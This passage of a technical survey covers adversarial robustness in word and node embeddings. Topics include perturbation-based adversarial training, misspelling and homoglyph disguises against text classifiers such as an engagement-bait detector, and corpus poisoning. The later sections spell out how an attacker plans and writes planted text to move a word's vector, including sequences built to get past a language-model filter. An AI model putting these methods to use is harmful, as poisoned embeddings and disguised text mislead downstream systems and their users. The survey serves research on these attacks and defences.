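They also measured how natural the perturbed film reviews were, using perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better. The original reviews had an average perplexity of 117.93. Unrestricted perturbations raised it to 122.53, and restricted ones to 123.86. Barham and Feizi's own method, which changes only the words with the largest perturbations and moves each towards a single neighbour, gave 119.02. Even with this method, a word's vector usually lands short of its neighbour or beyond it.

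#### What the training improved

In the main test, Dai and colleagues hid 20% of each network's links and tried to predict them from the vectors. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a real link ranks above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. The first three networks connect papers or web pages, and the last two connect scientists who have written papers together.

| Network | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial | Adversarial, real-node directions |
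|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.609 | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.655 |
| Citeseer | 0.609 | 0.608 | 0.656 | 0.653 |
| Wiki | 0.648 | 0.645 | 0.665 | 0.660 |
| CA-GrQc | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| CA-HepTh | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.692 | 0.688 |

Both adversarial versions improved every result. The average relative gains were 4.62% and 4.60%, each only about 0.029 in AUC.

Unrestricted adversarial training raised classification accuracy by a relative 5.06% on Cora, 6.45% on Citeseer and 5.21% on Wiki. The restricted version gained about half as much on Cora and Wiki, and 4.50% on Citeseer. On Cora, unrestricted training raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 68.27% to 74.71% with labels for 5% of the papers, but only from 84.54% to 85.65% with labels for 90%.

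Random noise made almost no difference. On Wiki, its average effect on classification was 0.16%. Dai and colleagues explain that random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any vector, so it hardly changes what the model learns.

Performance first improved as $\varepsilon$ increased, then fell sharply. The best values of $\varepsilon$ were 1.1 for Citeseer, 0.9 for Cora and about 0.5 for Wiki, the most densely linked of the three. One plausible reason for the drop is that a perturbation as long as the vector can cancel it completely, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

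The best value for Cora is less than half the 2.0 at which Dai and colleagues had shown the damage to ordinary vectors. They did not repeat that test on the adversarially trained vectors, so their results show that the new vectors are more useful, but not that they are harder to attack, even for someone who can change them directly.

### Noise on the output vectors

A language model also has output vectors that training can perturb. Wang, Gong and Liu (2019), in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, worked with models that summarise the preceding words in a vector $h$ and score each candidate word $j$ as $v_j\cdot h$. During training, the perturbation may move every output vector by up to $\varepsilon/2$ to make the right word $i$ less probable. The worst case moves the right word's vector against $h$ and all the others along $h$. Since the softmax depends only on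 differences between scores, this is equivalent to moving the right word's vector alone by

$$\delta_i=-\varepsilon\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

The perturbation lowers the correct word's score by $\varepsilon\|h\|$. The formula gives the exact worst case and needs no extra gradient calculation, so the method takes almost no extra time.

It also forces words apart. Suppose that in some context, word $i$ still scores higher than word $j$ after the penalty, so that

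$$(v_i-v_j)\cdot h>\varepsilon\|h\|$$

A dot product can't be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. So if a word scores higher than all the others in at least one context despite the penalty, its vector $v_i$ is more than $\varepsilon$ away from every other word's vector $v_j$.

The method improved an LSTM language model's test perplexity from 57.30 to 55.01 on the Penn Treebank and from 65.80 to 61.56 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The model predicted new text better than the baseline even though it fitted its training text less closely. Wang, Gong and Liu also added a little random noise to the input vectors to speed up training, and this noise may account for some of the gain. In English-to-German translation, the method raised the BLEU quality score from 27.30 to 28.43.

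The separation gives less protection against changes to the context than one might expect. An attacker has to move $h$ by a distance equal to the margin divided by $\|v_i-v_j\|$, and the training increases both the margin and $\|v_i-v_j\|$.

The noise was also very small. In most experiments, $\varepsilon$ was 0.005 times the length of the right word's vector. Suppose the output vectors of the right word and another word are as far apart as the right word's vector is long. If the right word outscores the other even after the penalty, it is guaranteed to keep the higher score only for changes to $h$ of up to 0.5% of $h$'s length. In the coffee example, replacing "cup" with "mug" moves $h$ by about 7%. Noise ten times larger made the language model underfit.

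Separation could even make synonym attacks easier, because all of these models used the same vectors for input and output. The training keeps synonyms such as "cup" and "mug" more than $\varepsilon$ apart if either can overcome the penalty. In Miyato and colleagues' film-review classifier, by contrast, the labels did not require the model to separate words of similar sentiment. The 15 nearest neighbours of "great" moved closer to it, from cosine distances of 0.244–0.399 to 0.159–0.331.

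### Better generalisation or resistance to attack

A model with a single parameter shows why training on perturbed inputs can improve predictions on unaltered data. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, consider a model that predicts $y$ as $\theta x$ and pays a penalty if its prediction changes when $x$ moves by a fixed amount $\delta$. The loss for each example is $(\theta x_i-y_i)^2+\theta^2\delta^2$, and the best parameter is

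$$\theta=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i (x_i^2+\delta^2)}$$

The perturbation appears only in the denominator, so it shrinks $\theta$ towards zero. Ridge regression, a standard remedy for overfitting, does the same.

If regularisation explains the gains, they should be largest for models that overfit. In *Using Adversarial Examples in Natural Language Processing*, Bělohlávek, Plátek and colleagues found this when they trained recurrent networks on eight datasets. Their small models gained nothing. A large model improved from 47.9% to 67.2% on one set of artificial reasoning questions, but fell from 73.8% to 68.3% on another. They conclude that the benefit shrinks as the training set grows, although their results do not follow this pattern consistently. When the task was to tell similar languages apart, adversarial training changed accuracy by +1.7 points with 10,000 examples, −1.0 with 70,000,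 −6.7 with 130,000 and +0.8 with 190,000. They also cite an earlier Stanford student project on film reviews that found no support for the method.

Miyato and colleagues provide some evidence of robustness to perturbed vectors. On test reviews, virtual adversarial training kept the loss under perturbation lower than ordinary training did. With plain adversarial training, the model eventually overfitted to the perturbed examples, because they came only from the labelled reviews. But neither Miyato and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues, Bělohlávek and colleagues, or Wang, Gong and Liu tested their models against an attacker who changes words or links. None of them trained CBOW against perturbed vectors either.

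Later studies of pretrained language models often had the same gap. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) criticises earlier work on perturbed vectors for ignoring robustness or testing it only on ANLI, a fixed set of difficult examples that can't adapt to the model's weaknesses as an attacker can.

Altinisik and colleagues made the missing comparison between training on perturbed vectors and training on altered texts, testing BERT sentiment classifiers against several text attacks. Perturbing vectors significantly improved accuracy on ordinary text, but training on altered texts protected the models better. Still, the researchers cite earlier findings that training on perturbed vectors tends to be more robust than randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many altered copies of a text.

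The difference probably arises because a fast gradient perturbation makes small changes to many word vectors at once, while a synonym attack makes a few larger changes, each ending exactly at another word's vector. When Gong and colleagues rounded small perturbations back to real words, most of the damage disappeared, so training on such perturbations uses many inputs that no typed text can produce.

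Perturbing vectors takes much less computation than attacking words, because it needs only one extra gradient calculation per batch, whereas a word attack has to search through possible substitutes for every text. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* notes that slow attacks had limited earlier training on altered words to a small set of examples generated in advance. These examples stay fixed while the model changes during training, so they may no longer target its current weaknesses.

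## Misspelled and disguised words

The word swaps in the previous sections replace one word in the model's vocabulary with another. An attacker can also misspell a word so that the model has no vector for it but a human reader still understands it.

### Words without a row

A lookup table only matches exact strings, so "cupp" is no closer to "cup" than "bicycle" is. In the coffee example, the original context favours "coffee" over "cement" by a margin of 2.5. If the attacker types "cupp", which has no row in the table, the margin falls to 1.3 when the program drops the word and to 1.0 when it uses a vector of zeros instead. Misspelling "hot" as well brings the margin to zero either way, because "poured" and "into" don't favour either answer.

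Losing a word only removes its support, but some misspellings match an unrelated word's row in the embedding table. For example, swapping two letters turns "cup" into "cpu", which may have a vector learned from a few texts about computers. This has the same effect as substituting a whole word, and it can add support for the wrong answer.

A common misspelling can get its own row in the embedding table if the training text contains it. But *Towards Robust Word Embeddings for Noisy Texts* (Doval, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2019) points out that the words around a misspelling are often misspelled too. "Friend" appears in "that's my best friend" and "frnd" in "dats my bst frnd", so the two words share little context. Its word2vec model was trained on 3.3 billion tokens of web text and tweets, but still had no row for 48.77% of the distinct misspelled words in the paper's tests.

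### Character n-grams in fastText

FastText reduces this problem by building a word's vector from its parts. As Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) describe in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, it marks the start and end of the word with `<` and `>`, then takes every run of three to six characters (the character n-grams). If $G_w$ is the set of these n-grams plus the whole word, and $z_g$ is the vector of each member, the input vector is

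$$u_w=\sum_{g\in G_w}z_g$$

Mikolov and colleagues describe a later version that instead adds the average of the n-gram vectors to the word's own vector. In both versions, an unknown word still gets a vector from its n-grams.

fastText splits "patient" into 22 n-grams. The misspelling "pateint" keeps only four of them: `<pa`, `pat`, `<pat` and `nt>`. It also loses the whole-word vector and gains 18 new n-grams, such as `tein`, which also occurs in "protein". Errors in the middle of a word destroy more n-grams than errors at the end. Replacing the "i" in "patient" would leave six intact, while replacing the last letter would leave 14. Short words are the most fragile. "Cup" and "cpu" have no n-grams in common, so fastText does no better there than a lookup table of word vectors.

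fastText may fail to match a misspelling to the intended word even when the two share many n-grams. In an example from Facebook AI (2019), the six nearest neighbours of "samallest" don't include "smallest". The misspelling keeps 18 of the 26 n-grams of "smallest", but 14 of those also occur in "tallest", so they do little to distinguish "smallest" from "tallest".

### Continuous Word2Vec

Researchers at Facebook and New York University tried to make the vector change gradually with the spelling. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, call their method Continuous Word2Vec. It first groups the vocabulary into clusters of similarly spelled words and picks one word at random from each cluster. In their tests this gave an index of about 385 words. Every word, known or not, then gets a spelling vector that lists its similarity to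 each index word:

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\begin{cases}2\min(|a|,|b|) & \text{if } a=b\\[2pt] \dfrac{\min(|a|,|b|)}{L(a,b)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $|a|$ is the length of word $a$, and $L(a,b)$ is the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn $a$ into $b$. If "patient" is an index word, it scores 14 against itself, "pateint" scores 3.5 and "bicycle" scores 1.

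A skip-gram network with one hidden layer then takes a word's spelling vector as input and predicts the spelling vectors of its neighbours. The word's embedding is its spelling vector $x$ multiplied by the first layer's matrix $E$. A misspelling that changes $x$ to $x'$ therefore moves the embedding by $(x'-x)E$, which is small if the spelling vectors are close. Because $E$ is trained on context, words with similar neighbours can also have close embeddings.

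"Continuous" is only loosely accurate, since a single edit to an index word cuts that word's own entry by at least half. The method can also confuse real words. Bhalerao and colleagues expect "probable" and "provable" to get the same spelling vector, and they list 26 dictionary words one letter away from "like", including "lice", "bike" and "Mike".

#### Ten kinds of disguise

The researchers sorted the disguises they found in Facebook posts and earlier papers into ten types. Two simple rules handle five of them before the text reaches the word vectors. One removes characters inserted between all the letters of a word, and the other maps look-alike characters to ordinary letters.

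| Disguise | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol between all letters | s.h.a.r.e | Removal rule |
| Space between all letters | s h a r e | Removal rule |
| Invisible spaces between letters | looks like "share" | Removal rule |
| Look-alike letters | shãre | Mapping rule |
| Several symbols drawn as one letter | SH/\RE | Mapping rule |
| Stray punctuation | shar!e | Word vectors |
| Neighbouring key | sharr | Word vectors |
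| Random spaces | sha re | Word vectors |
| Swapped letters | sahre | Word vectors |
| Repeated or missing vowels | sharee | Word vectors |

To test the vectors, Bhalerao and colleagues measured the correlation between the Levenshtein distance between words and the cosine distance between their vectors. It was 0.772 for dictionary words and 0.718 for words from Facebook posts, compared with 0.046 and 0.005 for fastText. The high correlations confirm that the vectors encode spelling, but a method that ignored meaning could score just as well on this test.

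A more useful test measured how far each disguise moved a word, divided by the average distance between random words. Swapping letters in dictionary words moved them by 0.043 in Continuous Word2Vec and 0.320 in fastText. But inserting random spaces moved words by 1.036 in Continuous Word2Vec, about as far as replacing them with random words, and by only 0.391 in fastText.

#### Results on a real classifier

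The classifier looked for "engagement bait", posts that ask readers to like, comment or share. With both kinds of word vectors, it averaged the vectors in a post and applied logistic regression to the result, so its input was much like CBOW's averaged context. The researchers disguised every test word longer than two characters, choosing one of the ten types at random. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is again chance.

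| Model | Original, no rules | Disguised, no rules | Original, with rules | Disguised, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous Word2Vec | not reported | not reported | 0.704 | 0.673 |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| fastText, 5,000 posts | 0.761 | 0.632 | 0.763 | 0.723 |
| fastText, 10,000 posts | 0.790 | 0.635 | 0.792 | 0.751 |
| fastText, 5,000 original and 5,000 disguised posts | 0.786 | 0.649 | 0.787 | 0.750 |

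The paper's abstract compares Continuous Word2Vec using the rules with fastText not using them, which makes the new vectors look better than they are. With the same rules, fastText scored higher on both original and disguised posts. Disguising the posts lowered Continuous Word2Vec's score slightly less (by 0.031, against 0.040 for the smaller fastText model), but its score on the original posts was already lower. Bhalerao and colleagues suggest that fastText did better because it has more parameters.

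The two rules recovered 0.091 of the 0.129 that the smaller fastText model lost, without reducing performance on original posts. Training on disguised posts helped much less. However, the researchers wrote the rules for the same types of disguise used in the test, and a real attacker could look for one that the rules miss.

### Training on misspellings

An alternative is to add misspellings to the training data, and Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, count this kind of data augmentation among the main defences. But for word embeddings, Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) argue in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings* that each misspelling is too rare to get a good vector from context, and that adding variants of every word would make the corpus impractically large.

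Their method, MOE, trains fastText on ordinary text and on a separate list of misspellings. For a misspelling $m$ of the word $e$, the score is the dot product of the summed n-gram vectors of $m$ with the input vector of $e$:

$$\hat s(m,e)=\sum_{g\in G_m}z_g\cdot u_e$$

Here $G_m$ leaves out the whole-word entry. The added loss is ordinary negative sampling with this score, where $N$ is a set of random wrong corrections and $\ell(x)=\log(1+e^{-x})$:

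$$L_{SC}=\sum_{(m,e)}\Big[\ell(\hat s(m,e))+\sum_{n\in N}\ell(-\hat s(m,n))\Big]$$

The full loss combines this with fastText's own loss $L_{FT}$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance, and the ratio of the corpus size $|T|$ to the number of misspelling pairs $|M|$ compensates for their different sizes:

$$L=(1-\alpha)L_{FT}+\alpha\frac{|T|}{|M|}L_{SC}$$

The list contained about 20 million pairs, which a program generated from corrections that people had made to their own search queries on Facebook.

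Edizel and colleagues found that MOE placed misspellings closer to the correct words than fastText did, even though 69% of the misspellings in that test were not on the training list. On the word-similarity test WordSim-353, MOE did better than fastText on heavily misspelled words but worse on correct and lightly misspelled ones. It also did worse on analogies of meaning between correctly spelled words, but better on grammatical ones.

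They also used the vectors in a program that labels each word's part of speech. The table gives its $F_1$ score. Every word in the misspelled test contained an error.

| Vectors | Clean training, clean test | Clean training, misspelled test | 10% misspelled training, misspelled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 94.33 | 30.47 | 65.70 |
| MOE, $\alpha=0.05$ | 94.25 | 28.52 | 68.92 |
| MOE, $\alpha=0.99$ | 90.91 | 32.57 | 61.36 |

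A small $\alpha$ has a negligible effect on performance on clean text, but it also gives negligible protection unless the labelling program has been trained on misspellings too. Misspelling a tenth of the words in the program's training data raised the fastText score by 35 points, and switching to MOE added only three more.

#### Bridge-words and character codes

Doval and colleagues avoid the need for a list of misspellings by deleting one letter at a time. "Friend" and "freind" both become "frind" or "frend" after one deletion, and these shared forms, called bridge-words, link the two spellings. If $E(w,c)$ is fastText's loss for predicting the neighbour $c$ from the word $w$, and $b_j$ is $w$ without its $j$-th letter, the new loss is

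$$E(w,c)+h\lambda\sum_j E(b_j,c)$$

The best version used the bridge-words half the time ($h$ is 1 or 0 at random) with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1. A low weight makes sense because some bridge-words are real words with other meanings, such as "fiend". The table gives correlations with human judgements of word similarity, multiplied by 100.

| Vectors | WordSim-353, clean | WordSim-353, misspelled | SimLex-999, clean | SimLex-999, misspelled |
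|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 69.1 | 13.7 | 32.2 | −10.9 |
| fastText | 72.7 | 38.1 | 33.5 | 7.3 |
| With bridge-words | 73.1 | 44.2 | 33.8 | 16.4 |

Accuracy on clean text hardly changed in most tests, although it fell from 74.8% to 73.4% on sorting questions by type. The main drawback was that training took four times as long as for fastText. The advantage was much smaller on real tweets. In four sentiment tests, bridge-words beat word2vec by 0.3 to 1.0 points, and plain fastText did worse than word2vec every time. Sentences usually contain enough known words to make up for a few missing ones, but an attacker would misspell the words that matter most.

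Robust Word Vectors (RoVe), a 2018 method, changes the model's input instead of adding a loss term. *Robust Embeddings Via Distributions* (2021) describes how RoVe encodes the beginning, middle and end of each word separately, then combines the result with the words on either side. According to Doval and colleagues, part of this encoding ignores letter order, so it is the same for "patient" and "pateint". However, different words can also share the same letters. Bhalerao and colleagues found that 312,790 words in a list of 466,551 have exactly the same letters as at least one other word. RoVe has to rely on the beginning, the end and the context to distinguish such words. Doval and colleagues could not get RoVe's software to work, so they did not compare its accuracy with that of their own method on clean or misspelled text.

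### Disguises that remain

None of these trained methods handles split words well. When Doval and colleagues inserted random spaces into sentences, the bridge-word vectors scored 17.2 on sentence similarity, slightly below fastText's 18.7. Removing spaces did less damage because a joined word still contains most of the original n-grams, and both methods scored 39.2.

Another problem is homoglyphs, which *Data interference* (2025) describes as characters that look the same or nearly the same but have different codes in Unicode, the standard for digital text. Replacing the "i" in "patient" with its Cyrillic look-alike destroys as many n-grams as an ordinary typo in the same position, but a reader sees no error. The new n-grams may never have occurred in training. FastText still finds vectors for them because it uses a fixed formula to assign every n-gram to one of two million shared slots,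 but unrelated n-grams may have shaped those vectors.

Unicode's normalisation rules can turn decorative letters into plain ones, but they treat look-alike Latin and Cyrillic letters as different, so a defence needs a separate list of look-alikes. Large language models can partly do without this list. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many look-alikes and restore the original characters. The researchers therefore asked a model about each candidate character and kept those it failed to identify, including a version of "7" that Google's Gemini did not recognise.

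### Subword tokenisers

Unknown words are rare in current language models because a tokeniser splits text into pieces (tokens) from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has its own vector. A common word is often a single token, but a typo can split it into several. In several tokenisers, "doctor" is one token and "doctro" becomes "doct" and "ro". Unlike fastText, these models don't add the vectors of a word's parts to the word's own vector, so the typo replaces the vector of "doctor" with the vectors of "doct" and "ro".

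*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers. It tested them on simple questions, including 40 general-knowledge questions in English, and on altered versions of these questions. English typos reduced accuracy by 8% to 24% in relative terms, and homoglyphs by 3% to 28%. Decorative Unicode letters reduced it by 59% on average, but by only 9% in the one model whose tokeniser normalised them. The model that read single bytes instead of longer tokens still lost 17% on English typos. Enlarging a model from 300 million to 7 billion parameters reduced the average loss over all alterations only from 26% to 22%. Some errors have nothing to do with how words are split into tokens. Changing "week" to "weak" made 6 of the 14 models give a wrong answer, though both are ordinary words with their own tokens.

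Finished commercial-scale models seem to lose less from an isolated error. In *LiteToken* (2026), disturbing a single token lowered performance by 1.78% for Qwen-3-8B and 0.98% for Qwen-3-32B. Removing leftover tokens, which the tokeniser had created as intermediate steps and rarely used, reduced these losses to 0.82% and 0.29%. These tokens have the same weakness as rare words in word2vec.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how changed characters and missing words affect sentence encoders. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a word altered 1.0 to 1.7. Nine encoders kept 51–63% of their performance on a sentence-similarity test when 10% of characters were replaced at random, and 87–89% when 10% of words were missing. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since replacing 10% of characters damages about 41%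 of five-letter words. Still, an encoder that read single characters kept 70% of its performance, while three encoders with the same training but subword tokenisers kept 49–55%. Training on misspelled text raised one encoder's figure from 52% to 59% but slightly reduced its performance on clean text.

Another approach is to vary how words are split into tokens during training, without changing the text. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) found that unusual splits reduced the accuracy of a normally trained one-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%. Training on random splits made models much more robust to unusual splits without reducing their accuracy on normal ones. But the test assumes that an attacker can choose the tokens directly. Someone who can only type text has to misspell a word to change its split, which also changes its letters.

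## Poisoning the training text to move a word

An attacker who swaps or misspells words has to alter every message the model reads. An attacker who gets text into the training corpus can instead change the vectors themselves, and everyone who uses the finished embedding gets the changed vectors.

In 2016, users of the message board 4chan tried something like this by hand in "Operation Google", replacing slurs in their posts with the names of technology companies. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes the campaign as an attack on Perspective, Google's tool for detecting abusive comments. A company name that repeatedly replaces a slur appears in the slur's usual contexts, and a model that learns from context has only those contexts as evidence of what the name means.

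Schuster and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. Their attacker picks a source word and wants either to make it a close neighbour of a target word or to move it from one group of related words to another. They called this corpus poisoning. In research on search engines, the term now also means adding malicious passages to the collection that a finished model searches, as in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025). Schuster's attacker instead changes the text before a model is trained on it.

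The attacker can post on sites from which developers collect text or, as the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes, use search engine optimisation to bring web crawlers to manipulated pages.

### Stating the goal as a number

Let $s$ be the source word, $P$ the set of words it should move towards and $N$ the set it should move away from. The attacker wants to increase

$$J=\frac{1}{|P|+|N|}\left(\sum_{t\in P}\text{sim}(s,t)-\sum_{t\in N}\text{sim}(s,t)\right)$$

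where $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two words' vectors after training on the poisoned corpus. Either set can be empty. To move "cement" towards "coffee", the attacker puts "coffee" in $P$ and leaves $N$ empty.

An attacker who wants a word to reach a certain rank among another word's neighbours needs to know how similar the two words must be. For "cement" to become one of the ten nearest neighbours of "coffee", it has to be more similar to "coffee" than the current tenth neighbour is. The attacker can measure the tenth neighbour's similarity in an embedding trained on clean text, then aim somewhat higher in case the poisoning moves "cement" less than planned.

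$J$ depends on an embedding that doesn't exist yet. To evaluate one candidate text exactly, the attacker would have to add it to the corpus and train a new embedding, which takes far too long to repeat for thousands of candidates. Schuster and colleagues therefore replace the similarity with a formula that uses only co-occurrence counts, which the attacker can update immediately.

### First-order and second-order proximity

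The simplest such formula, which measures how often two words occur together, fails for many synonyms because a writer usually picks one or the other. For example, "terrible" is among the three nearest GloVe neighbours of "horrible", but it came 3,675th when Schuster and colleagues ranked words by their PMI with "horrible".

Two words that occur together have first-order proximity, and two words that share context words, as "horrible" and "terrible" do, have second-order proximity. To measure both, take a table with a row for every word and a column for every context word, and fill it with

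$$m_{ij}=\max\left(\log X_{ij}-B_i-B_j,\;0\right)$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is the co-occurrence count, and $B_i$ and $B_j$ are offsets that adjust for how common each word is. With suitable offsets, this is the shifted PMI that SGNS scores approach in training. The first-order expression is the entry $m_{ij}$, rescaled to be comparable with a cosine. The second-order expression is the cosine between the rows for words $i$ and $j$. A combined expression averages the two.

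Some algebra shows why GloVe, with its summed vectors, needs the combination. The dot product of two finished vectors is

$$(w_i+\tilde w_i)\cdot(w_j+\tilde w_j)=\big(w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+\tilde w_i\cdot w_j\big)+\big(w_i\cdot w_j+\tilde w_i\cdot\tilde w_j\big)$$

Training fits the products in the first bracket to the logarithm of how often the two words appeared together, so that bracket is first-order. The second bracket is large when the words have similar vectors, which happens when they share contexts. Dot products of SGNS input vectors lack these first-order terms, which is consistent with the second-order expression alone giving slightly better results on SGNS.

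A small example shows how an attacker can use second-order proximity. Suppose the table has only four context words, "hot", "poured", "mixer" and "bag". The row for "coffee" is (3, 2, 0, 0) and the row for "cement" is (0, 2, 3, 2). Their cosine is 0.27. If the attacker plants enough text with "hot" near "cement" to raise that entry from 0 to 3, the cosine rises to 0.71. "Cement" and "coffee" still never appear in the same sentence, so searching the corpus for sentences that contain both would find nothing.

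### Why gradients fail and greedy steps work

For changes to a trained model's input, a gradient quickly identifies promising swaps. It is much less useful for choosing what to plant.

Suppose the corpus has $10^9$ pairs, "cement" occurs in 10,000 of them, and each context word occurs in 100,000. By chance, "cement" and "hot" would occur together about once. With five noise words per observed word, their entry stays at zero until they have occurred together more than five times. If they have never occurred together, a tiny increase in the count changes nothing, and the gradient for "hot" is exactly zero. Planting 100 such pairs would raise the entry to log(100/5), or about 3, which is the large improvement in the example.

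An attacker following the gradient would instead choose "poured", which already occurs near "cement" about 37 times. Raising that entry from 2 to 5 would bring the cosine to 0.45, but it would take about 700 extra pairs because the entry grows only with the logarithm of the count. A planted pair with "hot" changes the cosine about 17 times as much, on average, as one with "poured".

Leaving out the cut-off at zero doesn't help, because the slope of the logarithm becomes infinite as the count approaches zero. Every context word that has never occurred near "cement" would then look infinitely promising. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, encountered this problem when they derived a gradient for GloVe. Their gradient is defined only for pairs of words that already occur near each other, so it can't be used to assess new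 text that brings two words together for the first time.

Schuster and colleagues use a greedy search, which evaluates steps of a realistic size. For every possible context word, the program tries several increases in the count and calculates how much each would raise the objective relative to the amount of text it needs. It keeps the best one, updates the table and repeats until it reaches the goal or runs out of budget. Each trial is fast because only one entry in the source word's row changes, so the program can update the cosine without recalculating the whole sum.

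The logarithm also makes the search spread its additions across several words. After the first 100 pairs with "hot", raising the entry by another 3 would take 1,900 more. The search soon gains more by adding another word that occurs near "coffee" but not yet near "cement".

### Writing the text

The search determines how many of each word pair to add, such as 100 more pairs of "cement" with "hot", and the attacker then needs text that contains them. For second-order proximity, the attacker writes short sequences with the source word in the middle and the chosen context words around it. An 11-word sequence, for example, has room for five context words on each side. For first-order proximity, the attacker puts the source and target words next to each other.

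The best places to insert context words are beside the source word. GloVe counts a word at distance $d$ as $1/d$ of a co-occurrence. Word2vec chooses the width of each window at random up to a maximum, so with a maximum of five it always uses the adjacent word but uses the fifth word a fifth of the time. In an 11-word sequence with the source word in the middle, the ten context words together count as much as about 4.6 adjacent words in GloVe and, on average, 6 in word2vec.

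The context words also occur near each other in the planted text, which moves their vectors too. This side effect is small if the context words are common, because the planted text is a tiny part of all the text they appear in. The planted sequences are word lists that don't read like English, but Schuster and colleagues also show how to generate plausible sentences that get past a language-model filter.

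### The Wikipedia benchmark

Schuster and colleagues tested the attack on 100 pairs of source and target words in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, allowing up to 1,250 added sequences per pair. The table gives the median neighbour rank, where 1 means the nearest neighbour.

| Model | Before the attack | After up to 1,250 added sequences |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | about 192,000 | 2 |
| SGNS | about 183,000 | 37 |
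| CBOW with hierarchical softmax | about 220,000 | 204 |

With twice the budget, the median rank was 10 for SGNS and 26 for CBOW.

These are very large movements for so little text. If each sequence has 11 words, 1,250 of them come to less than 14,000 words, or about one in 100,000 in a corpus as large as the 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia that Levy and Goldberg used. The attacker's influence depends more on the planted share of the source word's occurrences than on the planted share of the corpus, because a word's vector depends mostly on the text around that word. The planted sequences would supply 93% of the occurrences of a word that appears 100 times in genuine text, 1.2% for a word that appears 100,000 times, and all of them for a word that the attacker has invented.

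The ranks suggest that GloVe is the easiest of the three to poison and CBOW the hardest. But CBOW offers little protection, because doubling the attacker's text from 1,250 short sequences to 2,500 lowered its rank from 204 to 26, which is better for the attacker than the SGNS result at the original budget.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the objectives. GloVe used a window of ten words on each side, while the other two models used five. A wider window gives the source word more neighbours at both planted and genuine occurrences, so it is hard to predict whether it helps or hinders the attacker. GloVe's summed vectors may also have helped the attacker.

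The quality of the attacker's plan probably matters as well. The expressions behind it come from theories of what GloVe and SGNS fit to the counts, and there is no equally good theory for CBOW. CBOW's worse rank may mean that the attacker chose the text poorly, and a method designed for CBOW could do better. The benchmark therefore gives a lower bound on each model's vulnerability to poisoning, but no upper bound.

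#### Planning without the victim's corpus or model

The attacker doesn't need the victim's whole corpus. Attacks that Schuster and colleagues planned from a 10% sample of it still worked on the full corpus. This is plausible because, in a random tenth of the text, the count for a pair, the counts for both words and the total number of pairs all fall to about a tenth, and these changes cancel out in the PMI formula. The sample is least reliable for pairs that occur only a few times, since many of them will be missing from it. The attacker also has to add about ten times as many pairs to the full corpus as to the sample. Ten pairs of "cement" and "hot" would raise their entry to 3 in the sample, but the full corpus would need 100.

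Attacks planned for one algorithm also worked on others. This matters more to a defender than how the three models rank, because keeping the choice of algorithm secret doesn't stop the attack. All three models learn from much the same co-occurrences, so text that gives "cement" the contexts of "coffee" moves the word in a similar direction in each.

### Poisoning the links of a network

Researchers have attacked DeepWalk, which treats random walks through a network as sentences, by adding or removing links before training. Changing one link changes many possible walks, so it resembles editing a phrase that occurs in many documents. Attackers cannot directly use gradients to choose which links to change, because random walk sampling has no gradient with respect to the links.

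The solution is to skip the walks and calculate the table that they would produce on average. Let $A$ be the table of links, with a 1 where two nodes are connected, and let $D$ hold the number of links of each node. Then $P=D^{-1}A$ gives the probability of stepping from one node to another. With a window of $T$ steps and $b$ noise nodes for each observed one, DeepWalk approximately factorises the table $\log\max(M,1)$, where

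$$M=\frac{\text{vol}(A)}{T\,b}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{T}P^r\right)D^{-1}$$

and $\text{vol}(A)$ is the sum of all entries of $A$. Each entry of $M$ compares how often a walk from one node reaches another within $T$ steps with how often chance would take it there. Its logarithm is a shifted PMI, so this is the same kind of table that the word attack uses.

#### Bringing two nodes together

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, used this table to raise or lower the similarity of a chosen pair of nodes. They temporarily let every link have a strength between 0 and 1, followed the gradient, and then added the missing links whose strength was closest to 1. To make the gradient manageable, they held the context vectors fixed. Each node's vector then depended only on its own row of the table, so they could calculate how it responded to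 a change in any entry.

The attacker could not link the target nodes $i$ and $j$ directly. To bring them together, the method tended to link $i$ to the neighbours of $j$, and $j$ to the neighbours of $i$. This is the same "hot cement" strategy, although nobody had programmed the method to use it. When the rules also forbade any link that touched $i$ or $j$, the method linked the neighbours of one to the neighbours of the other, and the similarity between $i$ and $j$ still rose.

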